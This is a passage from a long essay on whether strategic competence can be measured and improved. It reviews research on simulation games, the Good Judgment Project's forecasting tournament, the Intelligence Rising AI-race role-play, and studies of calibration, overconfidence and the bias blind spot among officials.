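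Delay also makes strategic competence hard to measure, because a decision can look good at first and do harm later. *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure* (Bakken, 1989) studied an investment game with this kind of misleading feedback. Players who did well talked about specific concerns for the system's future state, while those who did badly were less likely to think about the future.

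Later research points to a clear relation between intelligence and performance on complex problems. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies of 13,740 people and found an average correlation of 0.43. The relation matters because raising IQ might do little for officials who manage complex systems if IQ really had no bearing on success in Lohhausen.

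The correlation between intelligence and performance depends heavily on the type of simulation. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) gives a correlation of 0.58 for very small artificial systems, with only a few variables, and 0.34 for simulations that resemble real life, such as running a factory or a town. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so intelligence accounts for about 34% of the differences between people's performance on the small systems and about 12% on the lifelike ones.

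Unreliable scores probably explain part of the Lohhausen result. *The Impact of Symmetry* attributes the low correlations in early simulations to unreliable scores and to flaws in the simulations' design. The score from a single run depends partly on luck. If the same people ran the town again, some of the best mayors would do badly and some of the worst would do well.

Psychologists measure reliability by how closely two sets of scores from the same people agree. Assuming that the IQ test itself is perfectly reliable, the effect on a correlation is:

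observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the simulation score)

Suppose the true correlation between IQ and skill at running the town is 0.6, and scores from two runs correlate at only 0.25. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3. In a small group, chance could easily hide a correlation of that size.

Süß and Kretzschmar had 137 school students run a simulated shirt factory and found that both reasoning ability and prior knowledge predicted success. They conclude that there is too little evidence to treat complex problem solving as a separate ability. This favours TsviBT's view that much of other kinds of thinking depends on general intelligence.

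Dörner and Funke draw nearly the opposite lesson. They object that researchers have made their simulations so simple that they no longer contain complex problems. An international test of school students in 2012, for example, used simulated ticket machines and MP3 players. Such tests produce reliable scores in the time a school timetable allows, but learning to use a ticket machine is very different from making political decisions. Simulations tend to produce less reliable scores the more closely they resemble governing.

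The correlation of 0.34 for lifelike simulations is close to the 0.3 used in the earlier calculation about IQ and strategic skill. This gives some support to the idea that intelligence helps, but that most very intelligent people are not exceptional strategists. The correlation is only a rough guide, because participants who play the mayor of Lohhausen have no rival who studies their plans and responds to them.

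### Why results do not reveal skill

An alternative to laboratory tests is to look at what people have achieved. This works for chess players, who play hundreds of games with clear winners, but people who choose strategies for governments and AI companies make far fewer comparable decisions.

Suppose a strategist choosing between two options is right 60% of the time. Ten decisions would be nearly useless for distinguishing the strategist from a coin toss, because the coin has a 38% chance of being right at least six times and the strategist has a 37% chance of being right fewer than six times.

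A common statistical standard is to allow the coin a 5% chance of passing as skilled, while giving the real strategist an 80% chance of passing. The number of decisions this requires is approximately:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 150

On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 20% lie more than 0.842 above it. Over 150 decisions, the coin is right about 75 times on average and the strategist about 90 times, each with a standard deviation of about 6, so a pass mark of 86 separates them fairly well. A strategist who is right 70% of the time would need only about 37 decisions to show it, but one who is right 55% of the time would need more than 600.

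Few leaders make 150 major decisions about AI in a career. The decisions also have to be independent. If ten choices all rest on the belief that advanced AI is dangerous, they are likely to be right or wrong together, so they provide little more evidence than one choice.

Good strategists are also hard to pick out of a large group, because the people who pass by luck can outnumber them. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 are right 60% of the time and the other 990 are right half the time. After each has made 150 independent decisions, about 8 of the 10 will have reached the pass mark of 86 correct, but so will about 43 of the others.

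We can judge strategic competence from a long record of decisions only if we can tell which decisions were right. Suppose a minister signs an AI treaty and ten years pass without a disaster. The treaty may have prevented one, or the models may never have been dangerous, and nobody can rerun the decade without the treaty to find out.

Opponents also adapt, so a strategy can stop working once it has succeeded. In Gill and Prowse's experiment, 30 was close to the ideal choice in the first round. By the tenth round, groups of only high scorers were picking 4.3 on average, and a player who still chose 30 would have had almost no chance of winning. Rival companies and governments learn too, so a negotiator who outmanoeuvred them ten years ago may have used a method they now expect.

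People can also agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was a success. If a pause delays advanced AI by five years, someone who mainly fears extinction may count it as a success, while someone with a disease that AI might have helped to cure could reasonably see it as a failure. Süß and Kretzschmar describe a similar difficulty in simulations. Researchers need a well-defined goal to compare people's scores, but real problems rarely have one. When the goals are vague, a participant may score low for failing at something they were not trying to do.

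### Enhancing a trait without a good measure

Without a way to measure strategic competence, an instructor cannot tell whether a course has improved it. Dörner and Funke describe an experiment in which training increased people's knowledge of a complex system but did not make them better at controlling it. The researchers discovered this because the simulation let them measure knowledge and control separately. Someone teaching strategy to ministers might have only exam marks and course feedback, and could easily mistake better knowledge for better strategy.

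Selection has the same weakness. A government that wants to promote its best strategists has to rely partly on reputation, which also reflects charisma, connections and luck. The obstacle is even greater for genetic methods, because without a valid measure of strategic competence, researchers cannot collect the data for a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants.

People trying to enhance strategic competence could measure a substitute, such as performance in a simulation. Suppose the substitute's correlation with real strategic competence is 0.3. People who score two standard deviations above the mean on the substitute would average only 0.6 standard deviations (0.3 × 2) above the mean in the real trait. Much of their advantage would come from other things the simulation measures, perhaps experience with computer games or a willingness to act quickly. Training people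 on the substitute could, like brain training, raise scores on the practised task but barely improve the skill itself.

A poor substitute for strategic competence can also do harm. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes an analogy with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. Strength alone would be disastrous, but it would do little harm if the child also gained an adult's self-control. Improving only operational strategy could be similarly dangerous. Operational strategy is easier to test than grand strategy, because the tester can set a goal and see who reaches it. A programme built on such tests might make people much better at winning races but no better at asking whether to race, and some of them would presumably go to work for AI companies.

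In a reply to *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, TsviBT says he thinks better tests are a more manageable problem than the biotechnology. He expects that a crash programme to develop strong reprogenetics would be very difficult and expensive and might not work. He thinks, though not confidently, that a crash programme on measurement would probably work well enough to bring a significant part of the benefit.

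He was discussing personality traits and wisdom, and strategic competence may be harder to measure. Writing test questions is easy, but psychologists also have to show that people who do well on the test make better decisions outside it. One career is too short to provide this evidence, but psychologists can pool many. Suppose people are right 55% of the time on average, their true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each person has made ten decisions that can be scored. A test that correlates 0.5 with true skill would then correlate about 0.27 with these short records. Fewer than 100 people would be enough to detect that correlation by the same statistical standard as before. So researchers could show that a test works in general, even though ten decisions would never be enough to identify a particular person as a good strategist.

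This supports TsviBT's optimism, but only about the shortage of decisions. Pooling does not help with the other difficulties, because somebody still has to determine which decisions were right. Researchers therefore need judgements with clear outcomes. Forecasting tournaments can provide thousands of these by asking people to assign probabilities to events that will soon either happen or not. But the organisers usually choose the questions, so a high score is no evidence that a forecaster would have picked the right problem to work on.

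## Forecasting and crisis exercises: the parts of strategy that can be practised and scored

Forecasting is the best-measured part of strategic judgement. A forecaster can answer a hundred questions in a year, and organisers can word each one so that nobody will later dispute the answer. In 2012, for example, the organisers of one tournament asked for the chance of a "significant" outbreak of bird flu in China that year, which they defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties.

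Every answer also gets the same kind of score, usually the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. In this tournament's version, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

A forecast on a single question is still weak evidence of skill. In September 2011 the same tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a confrontation, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, about the same as a steady forecast of 15% would have, and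 did worse than untrained people working alone. The teams' method was sound, but it took results from many more questions to show this.

### The Good Judgment Project

The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the American intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, each group could use any mix of strategies, and the most accurate group won. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, whose members included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock.

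*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of experiments that the project also ran on its own volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to a type of training and a way of working. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. In the second year the researchers kept the most effective options.

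The training took about 45 minutes. Its main lesson was to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A forecaster judging whether a president will lose power within six months, for example, should first find out how often presidents in that position do, then adjust for the details. The course also taught people to average several estimates, extend trends with care and watch for errors such as overconfidence. An alternative course taught people to imagine a wider range of futures and to use decision trees.

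Among people who worked alone, probability training improved Brier scores by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The trained group was still ahead at the end of each season, eight to ten months after the course. But forecasters could reopen the material at any time, and the project revised the course from year to year, so it is unclear how long the benefit of a single session would last.

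In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on similar past cases tended to be more accurate, but those based on advice about political analysis, such as identifying the key players, did not. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between trained and untrained people.

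Working in a team made a bigger difference than training. This table gives average Brier scores in the second year for forecasts made at different points in the life of a question:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
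| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members shared news articles and argued about the evidence. Working in a group can also make people conform or ignore information that only one member has, so the researchers taught teams how to explain forecasts and criticise them constructively. A government committee whose junior members defer to the minister might not see the same gain.

The superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, 60 people whom the project placed in five elite teams. They then pulled further ahead, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had mostly been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that high performers held their accuracy two years in a row, and it describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The project gave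 talented people a flattering title and equally keen colleagues at the same time, so its data cannot show how much the talent, the title and the colleagues each contributed. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, dispute the gains from training and teamwork. The usual Brier score starts counting from a person's first forecast, so people can improve their scores by waiting for more news. Schuler and colleagues rescored four years of forecasts, from 9,694 people on 498 questions, with a rule that accounts for timing and penalises late errors most, because late forecasts are easier. They conclude that, by this measure, training and teams "may not improve foresight".

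Their objection to the score is fair, but Mellers and colleagues had partly dealt with it by finding that both gains remained after they allowed for when people first answered and how often they updated. The choice of weights is also debatable, because a government preparing for a crisis needs to be right early, and a score that gives the most weight to the final days may not suit it. The case for teams looks stronger than that for training, because in the second year training made a statistically clear difference only in the middle period.

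### What predicts accuracy

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who had forecast in both of the first two years. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
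| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The first row partly reflects diligence, because people who return to a question can use the latest news. When the researchers looked only at first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. Repeated practice on the same question predicted accuracy in most analyses of the four years, but having taken part in an earlier season did not by itself significantly improve accuracy.

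The questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking measures whether people say they look for evidence against their own beliefs. Scores on it predicted forecasting accuracy only weakly, and did not predict it reliably when each year was analysed separately. People may misjudge how open-minded they are, or open-mindedness may matter less for these forecasting questions than psychologists expected.

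Intelligence was a more dependable predictor, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found the same over two seasons. The correlation of 0.22 probably understates its importance, because the volunteers were unusually able, scoring about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a test of cognitive reflection. But the advantage shrank over time, with the correlation between accuracy and scores on a test of visual patterns falling from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50. The less intelligent forecasters seem to have caught up, unlike in Gill and Prowse's guessing game, where the more intelligent players gained an advantage with practice.

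If intelligence directly causes accuracy, strong amplification of two standard deviations (30 IQ points) would improve accuracy by roughly 0.44 standard deviations (0.22 × 2). Joining a team improved it by about 0.6, and training by about 0.3. Better tests and a more typical group of people would probably raise the figure for intelligence. Even so, for this one skill, teamwork and a short course produced gains of the same order as those estimated for strong amplification, which is not yet possible. After the first year, the project found no sign that training helped more intelligent people any more or less than others, so the gains from training and intelligence might add up.

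Forecasting skill in the tournament was also stable. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 each. The groups remained more than half a standard deviation apart on later questions over the two years. Averages for a hundred people hide much of the luck in individual scores, so this does not show that 15 questions are enough to judge one official.

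### Testing the skill in an hour

Employers who want good forecasters cannot easily wait two years for results, so researchers at the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute have developed much shorter tests. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy at forecasting a wide range of events.

In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe a test in which some questions ask for forecasts of real quantities. People answer with five numbers in rising order. For next month's oil price, these might run from a price that is very likely too low to one that is very likely too high, which shows the person's uncertainty as well as their best guess. Other parts test whether people take account of how common something is and revise a probability by the right amount when they get new evidence.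 Both abilities predict forecasting accuracy even among people of equal general intelligence.

People who scored in the top fifth on the test were about as good at forecasting as known superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile, so an agency that hired only the top quarter would have rejected them.

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) tries to save more time by choosing tests to suit each person's skill level. Short tests could also ease the data shortage that holds back genetic research on strategic competence. A large study could give half a million people an hour-long test, but it couldn't put them all through a two-year tournament. The resulting polygenic score would predict forecasting skill, but perhaps little else about strategic competence.

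### Playing out a race to advanced AI

Role-play exercises try to reproduce how a minister's decisions change what rivals do, which forecasting can't teach because a forecaster's answer has no effect on whether, for example, North Korea tests a bomb. The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. The games lasted four to five hours on average.

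Usually 8 to 12 people play, in four teams. Two teams represent the governments of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions and divides its AI research between projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep some choices secret. A facilitator uses judgement and dice to work out the results for everyone at once.

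In the game, research gradually unlocks more powerful AI, up to systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. More than one team often reaches this level on the final turn, and the game ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe.

The companies in these games usually spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their own research into more capable systems. Governments tended to react to the problems of the previous generation of AI. Some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to automating much of the economy. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In quite a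 few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team a chance to delay its most advanced system. No team delayed over immediate safety concerns. Ignorance is unlikely to explain this, because in at least 25 of the games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. This fits the objection that leaders may understand the danger well but have no way out of the race.

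The result is weaker evidence of how real companies would behave, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and each team had its own conditions for victory. Players may also take more risks in a game than they would in reality.

There is no good evidence yet that people make better decisions after playing. The paper's findings come from the reflections of three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they leave the effects on players to a separate evaluation. They report becoming more worried about war between states over AI, and coming to see guarantees of each state's autonomy as essential to an agreement. Those may be good lessons, but people could learn a wrong lesson from a vivid game just as well.

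A better test, inspired by the Good Judgment Project, could randomly assign officials to play the game or to spend the same time on a written briefing, then ask both groups to forecast how real governments and companies will respond to new AI policies. Four of the 43 games were for AI companies, so some of the people whose decisions matter most are willing to take part.

### Teaching people to choose better plans

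A few people have tried to train people to choose which problems to work on. Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum, describes one attempt in *Rationality Research Report*. Arnold wants researchers working on existential risk to make plans ten times better than their current ones. In the planning exercise, people write down their goals and at least five plans for achieving them, examine the assumptions behind each plan, estimate its value, and improve the most promising ones. Arnold suspects the hardest step is giving up a favourite plan when another looks better.

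Arnold combines this with puzzles that take about three hours and have a right answer. The puzzles are as varied as possible, including physics problems and video games, so that people practise working out how to approach an unfamiliar problem. People then apply the same habits to their own work.

The trials were tiny. Arnold ran a one-day workshop and follow-up sessions with three trainee alignment researchers, and had tried the full comparison of real plans with only two other people. No one measured whether anyone's later plans were better. Arnold also observed that getting noticeably better at the physics puzzles took 40 hours of practice, which is a lot to ask of a busy official.

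The main doubt, which also undermined brain training, is that people may get better at the exercises and at nothing else. One commenter argued that most of the work in breaking down a problem depends on detailed knowledge of the subject, so general advice soon stops helping. Another had found that most ordinary plans are already close to the best available, and that looking for one a hundred times better wastes time. Arnold replied that habits such as asking what the goal is and what would provide quick feedback are useful in many fields. Arnold also thinks they matter most for ambitious problems without established methods, which would include much of AI governance.

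Arnold's programme is partly a response to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills in four-day workshops. By Arnold's account, CFAR introduced people to many techniques in the hope that each person would find one to three immediately useful. Arnold prefers to teach one connected set of skills over a week or two, followed by weekly practice for six to twelve months. The Good Judgment Project's results are some reason to favour regular practice, but its forecasters also received scores, and neither kind of workshop can easily score someone's life plans.

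Arnold suggests that a separate group should write the test questions, so that the instructor cannot teach to the test. Such a test might measure what Arnold calls "slow intelligence", using varied problems that take a capable person at least an hour. It would be expensive, and the people taking it would still not choose the problems themselves.

### Short questions and long plans

Tournaments have the same limitation. IARPA selected the questions for the Good Judgment Project, and they stayed open for an average of 102 days. As *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out, these near dates allowed the agency to check the forecasts. In its third year, the project advised its forecasters to select the right questions, but this meant picking the ones from IARPA's list that they could answer best.

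A good forecasting score therefore does not show that someone is good at grand strategy, where the largest mistakes in AI policy may lie. People who forecast well over short periods may also do worse over longer ones. In research that Tetlock began in the 1980s, political experts made forecasts up to five years ahead, and many struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. Those experts had no forecasting course or regular scores, which might have helped them, but the later tournament did not test forecasts that far ahead.

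Supporters of tournaments can reply that every long-range plan depends on claims about the near future. Suppose a minister's plan for an AI treaty needs four things to happen over the next year, and the minister gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The plan has about a 66% chance of getting through the year (0.9⁴). But if events to which the minister gives a 90% chance happen only 75% of the time, the true figure is nearer 32% (0.75⁴), which could be reason enough to prepare an alternative.

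Scores also make it harder to forget past errors or overreact to them. Mellers and colleagues describe how intelligence analysts, criticised for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, became more inclined to see threats and were then criticised for seeing weapons in Iraq that did not exist. A long public record of accuracy would let an agency respond to its overall performance rather than its latest failure. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, hope that the same accountability could make policy debates less polarised.

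This works only where people with different long-range views also make different near-term forecasts. One adviser may think AI will escape human control once it surpasses human researchers, while another thinks it will stay manageable, and both may make identical forecasts about next year's models. To learn anything from a tournament, they would first have to find a near-term event they disagree about. Finding one takes strategic skill, which the Good Judgment Project did not score its forecasters on.

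## Self-awareness: judging the limits of one's own judgement

A forecaster can improve their Brier score by learning more about the world or by judging more accurately how much they already know. The second skill is part of self-awareness. Suppose a minister approves the release of an AI model only when at least 90% sure that it is safe. The minister expects at most one in ten approvals to be a mistake, but if they are right only 60% of the time at that level of confidence, four in ten will be mistakes.

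Self-awareness includes calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. It also includes the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). Self-awareness also includes insight into motives, which means knowing why they believe or want something.

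A person can have good calibration, the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, or awareness of their own biases without having the other two. Suppose a minister answers ten yes-or-no questions about an AI treaty, gets six right, and is 60% sure of every answer. The minister is perfectly calibrated, but an aide would have no idea which four answers to check. A second minister also gets six right, but is 90% sure of the right answers and 80% sure of the wrong ones. This minister is much too confident, but an aide who knew the pattern could trust the answers given at 90% and check those given at 80%. Either minister might also fail to notice that they asked only about the treaty's costs because their party opposes it.

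Experiments can also separate confidence from sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. In *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* (2017), people judging more variable evidence became less confident in both their right and wrong answers, but their sensitivity changed much less.

### What overconfidence costs

The forecasting tournament's version of the Brier score ran from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers use a version half that size, in which a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 90% and is right 60% of the time will average:

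0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better. More generally, if a person says p and is right a fraction f of the time, the average score is:

f × (1 − f) + (p − f)²

The first part reflects how much the person doesn't know, and the second is a penalty for poor calibration. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the first part is always 0.24:

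| Stated confidence | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Being right 60% of the time instead of 50% gains only 0.01 here, and anyone who claims to be more than 70% sure loses that whole gain. People with modest knowledge therefore benefit from it only if they recognise how limited it is.

The score can also be misleading. The minister who was 60% sure of everything scores better (0.24) than the overconfident colleague (0.26), even though the colleague's answers are more useful to an aide who knows the pattern. Other people can use a record of past answers to correct for steady overconfidence, but they can't correct for confidence that is no guide to which answers are right.

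### How overconfident are officials?

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured the calibration of 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. He surveyed them between 2015 and 2023, while they were studying at military colleges in the United States, Canada and Europe. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from organisations such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. In most classes more than 90% took part, so the results do not come mainly from people with a special interest in forecasting.

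Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which produced more than 60,000 judgements in all. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compares the officials with the Good Judgment Project's volunteers and with members of the public whom he recruited online:

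| Stated chance | True for officials | True for Good Judgment Project volunteers | True for online public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The comparison with the project's volunteers is a little unfair because the volunteers could look things up and choose which questions to answer, whereas Friedman told the officials not to look anything up. The online group is a closer match because its members took the same survey as one of the American classes. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that Friedman has also found similar overconfidence among students and financial professionals.

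The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

The officials were also too ready to believe that statements were true. When they gave statements a 90% chance of being true, 57% were true, an error of 33 percentage points. When they gave a 10% chance, which expresses just as much certainty, 32% were true, an error of 22 points. The choice of statements could have caused this difference, so Friedman gave some officials one version of a question and others its reverse. For example, he asked some whether the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others whether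 Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 pairs, the mean total was 110%, and the total exceeded 100% in 244 of them.

A minister could get a different impression of the same risk depending on how an aide words the question. Suppose one group of analysts gives a 66% chance that a rival government will cheat on an AI treaty, while another gives a 44% chance that it will comply. These estimates add up to 110%, and scaling them down to total 100% gives 60% and 40%. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities together. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. The analysts might have been less certain if they had treated rockets as a rival explanation from the start.

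The survey measured quick intuitions about questions with nothing at stake, and the size of the overconfidence partly depends on the questions. If a survey includes many surprising facts, even careful people will look overconfident. But Friedman repeated the comparison with forecasts and with verbal answers such as "almost certain", and the officials were overconfident in both cases.

Professional analysts are not always overconfident. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit, which were not confident enough. He also cites 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence reports, which were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Both collections are much smaller, but they come from real work and suggest that intuitive overconfidence need not carry over into an agency's finished reports. Senior officials may still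 act on intuition because they often lack the time for careful analysis or choose not to ask for it.

### Do leaders think like the public?

Much of the other research on self-awareness uses students or online volunteers, so its value for AI governance depends on how closely leaders resemble them. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined this in 2022 by combining studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants or military officers. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%.

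In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found that this result survived most of their checks. But they also found that, of the 139 comparisons left after they removed unsuitable ones, the experiment had a significant effect on the public in only 28 and on the elite group in only 30. Two groups that don't respond to an experiment will look alike even if they think very differently.

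In 19 of the 30 cases (63%) where the elite group reacted, its reaction differed significantly from the public's. That figure is probably too high because many of the elite samples were small, so picking out the cases with clear effects also picks out cases where chance made the elite look unusual.

When Guntermann and Lenz left out the experiments that tested well-established psychological biases, the share of significant differences between elites and the public rose from 23% to 30%. This suggests that elites resemble the public more closely on familiar biases than on other matters. Overconfidence is one of the most familiar biases, and the officials Friedman studied were about as overconfident as the online public. It is therefore reasonable to expect ministers and executives to be overconfident too, though they may respond differently from the public to a particular argument or policy.

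### Training people to know what they know

Friedman also tested training that took about two minutes. He randomly chose 689 officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier classes before answering the questions, while another 643 went straight to the questions. The material included a graph comparing the chances people gave to statements with how often those statements were true, and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain.

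The trained group averaged 0.274 and the untrained group 0.291, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The trained officials were also more cautious, with answers averaging 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the others. Friedman attributes about 91% of the improvement to this extra caution.

This improvement is impressive for a two-minute lesson, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always says 50%. They answered the questions immediately after the lesson, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have helped a month later. The lesson also taught them to lower their confidence, which helps overconfident people but could make others' scores worse. Suppose a cautious analyst says 80% and is right 90% of the time, for an average score of 0.10. If the lesson persuades the analyst to say 70% instead, the score worsens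 to 0.13.

An agency would therefore do better to measure its own staff first and give each person their results. Friedman did this for the officials after the survey, and the whole procedure took about 20 minutes per class. Longer courses can help too. Friedman cites an experiment by Megan Kelly and David Mandel in which six instructional videos made intelligence analysts' judgements more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's course also improved forecasts.

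Sensitivity is harder to train than average confidence. It is also harder to measure, because people who are good at a task tend to find it easier to tell when they have gone wrong. Researchers allow for this with a ratio called metacognitive efficiency:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′

d′ measures how well people tell the options apart, and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, on the same scale. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that their confidence reflects all the information they used to answer. A course that only makes everyone more cautious may not change this ratio.

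Officials may not need separate training in self-awareness for every subject they deal with. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) found that people with high metacognitive efficiency on one type of task tended to have it on others, though the link was only partial, so some of the skill still depends on the subject. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, reported that the benefits of training can also carry over from one type of task to another.

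In these laboratory tasks, people typically choose between two options and say how sure they are, and the researcher knows the right answer. Transferring a skill from one such task to another is a much smaller step than transferring it to a treaty negotiation, and brain training mostly failed to improve performance on tasks very different from those practised.

Practice may also account for some of the gains. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) is about when people rely on external aids instead of their own minds. Participants began by underestimating themselves, which shows that people are not overconfident about everything. Their average underconfidence fell from 14.5 points to 6.3 over the experiment, with significant drops both in the group that received feedback and in the group that didn't.

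### The bias blind spot

Psychologists can't use surveys to score insight into motives in the same way, because they have no way to check people's answers against their actual reasons. Instead, they ask people how prone they are to various biases and how prone other people are. Most rate themselves as less biased than average, a pattern called the bias blind spot. Professionals show it too. Forensic experts, for example, see bias as a problem in their colleagues' work but much less in their own.

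One explanation is that people judge themselves by looking inward and other people by watching what they do. An official who accepts a plan from a general they admire may search their memory for any sign that admiration affected the decision, find none, and conclude that it had no effect. But many biases work outside awareness, so looking inward would not reveal them. An onlooker sees only that the official keeps agreeing with someone they admire, and concludes that admiration is affecting the official's decisions.

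Greater intelligence does not seem to remove the blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people about common reasoning errors, such as judging a decision by its outcome. People who scored higher on tests of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. People who thought they were less biased than others usually did no better on tasks that tested for the same biases.

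In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire to measure people's blind spots about 14 biases, and found that scores were largely separate from intelligence and general decision-making ability. People with larger blind spots gave less weight to advice and gained less from training meant to reduce a different bias. The ministers who most need to doubt their own judgement may therefore benefit least from such training.

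Later work gives some reason to be cautious about the whole idea. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,057 people, which found a blind spot for every bias they asked about. In the first, people rated the average participant's bias at 4.73 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their own at 4.20. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.20 with the size of the blind spot in both experiments. The researchers tested ability directly, whereas West and colleagues had relied partly on self-reported SAT scores.

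Some of the more able participants had reason to feel less biased, because those with higher scores tended to make smaller errors on three of the six bias tasks in the second experiment. But they did not seem to know which biases they were better at avoiding. Participants who believed they were less prone to a particular bias than others did tend to show less of it, but only for one of the six biases.

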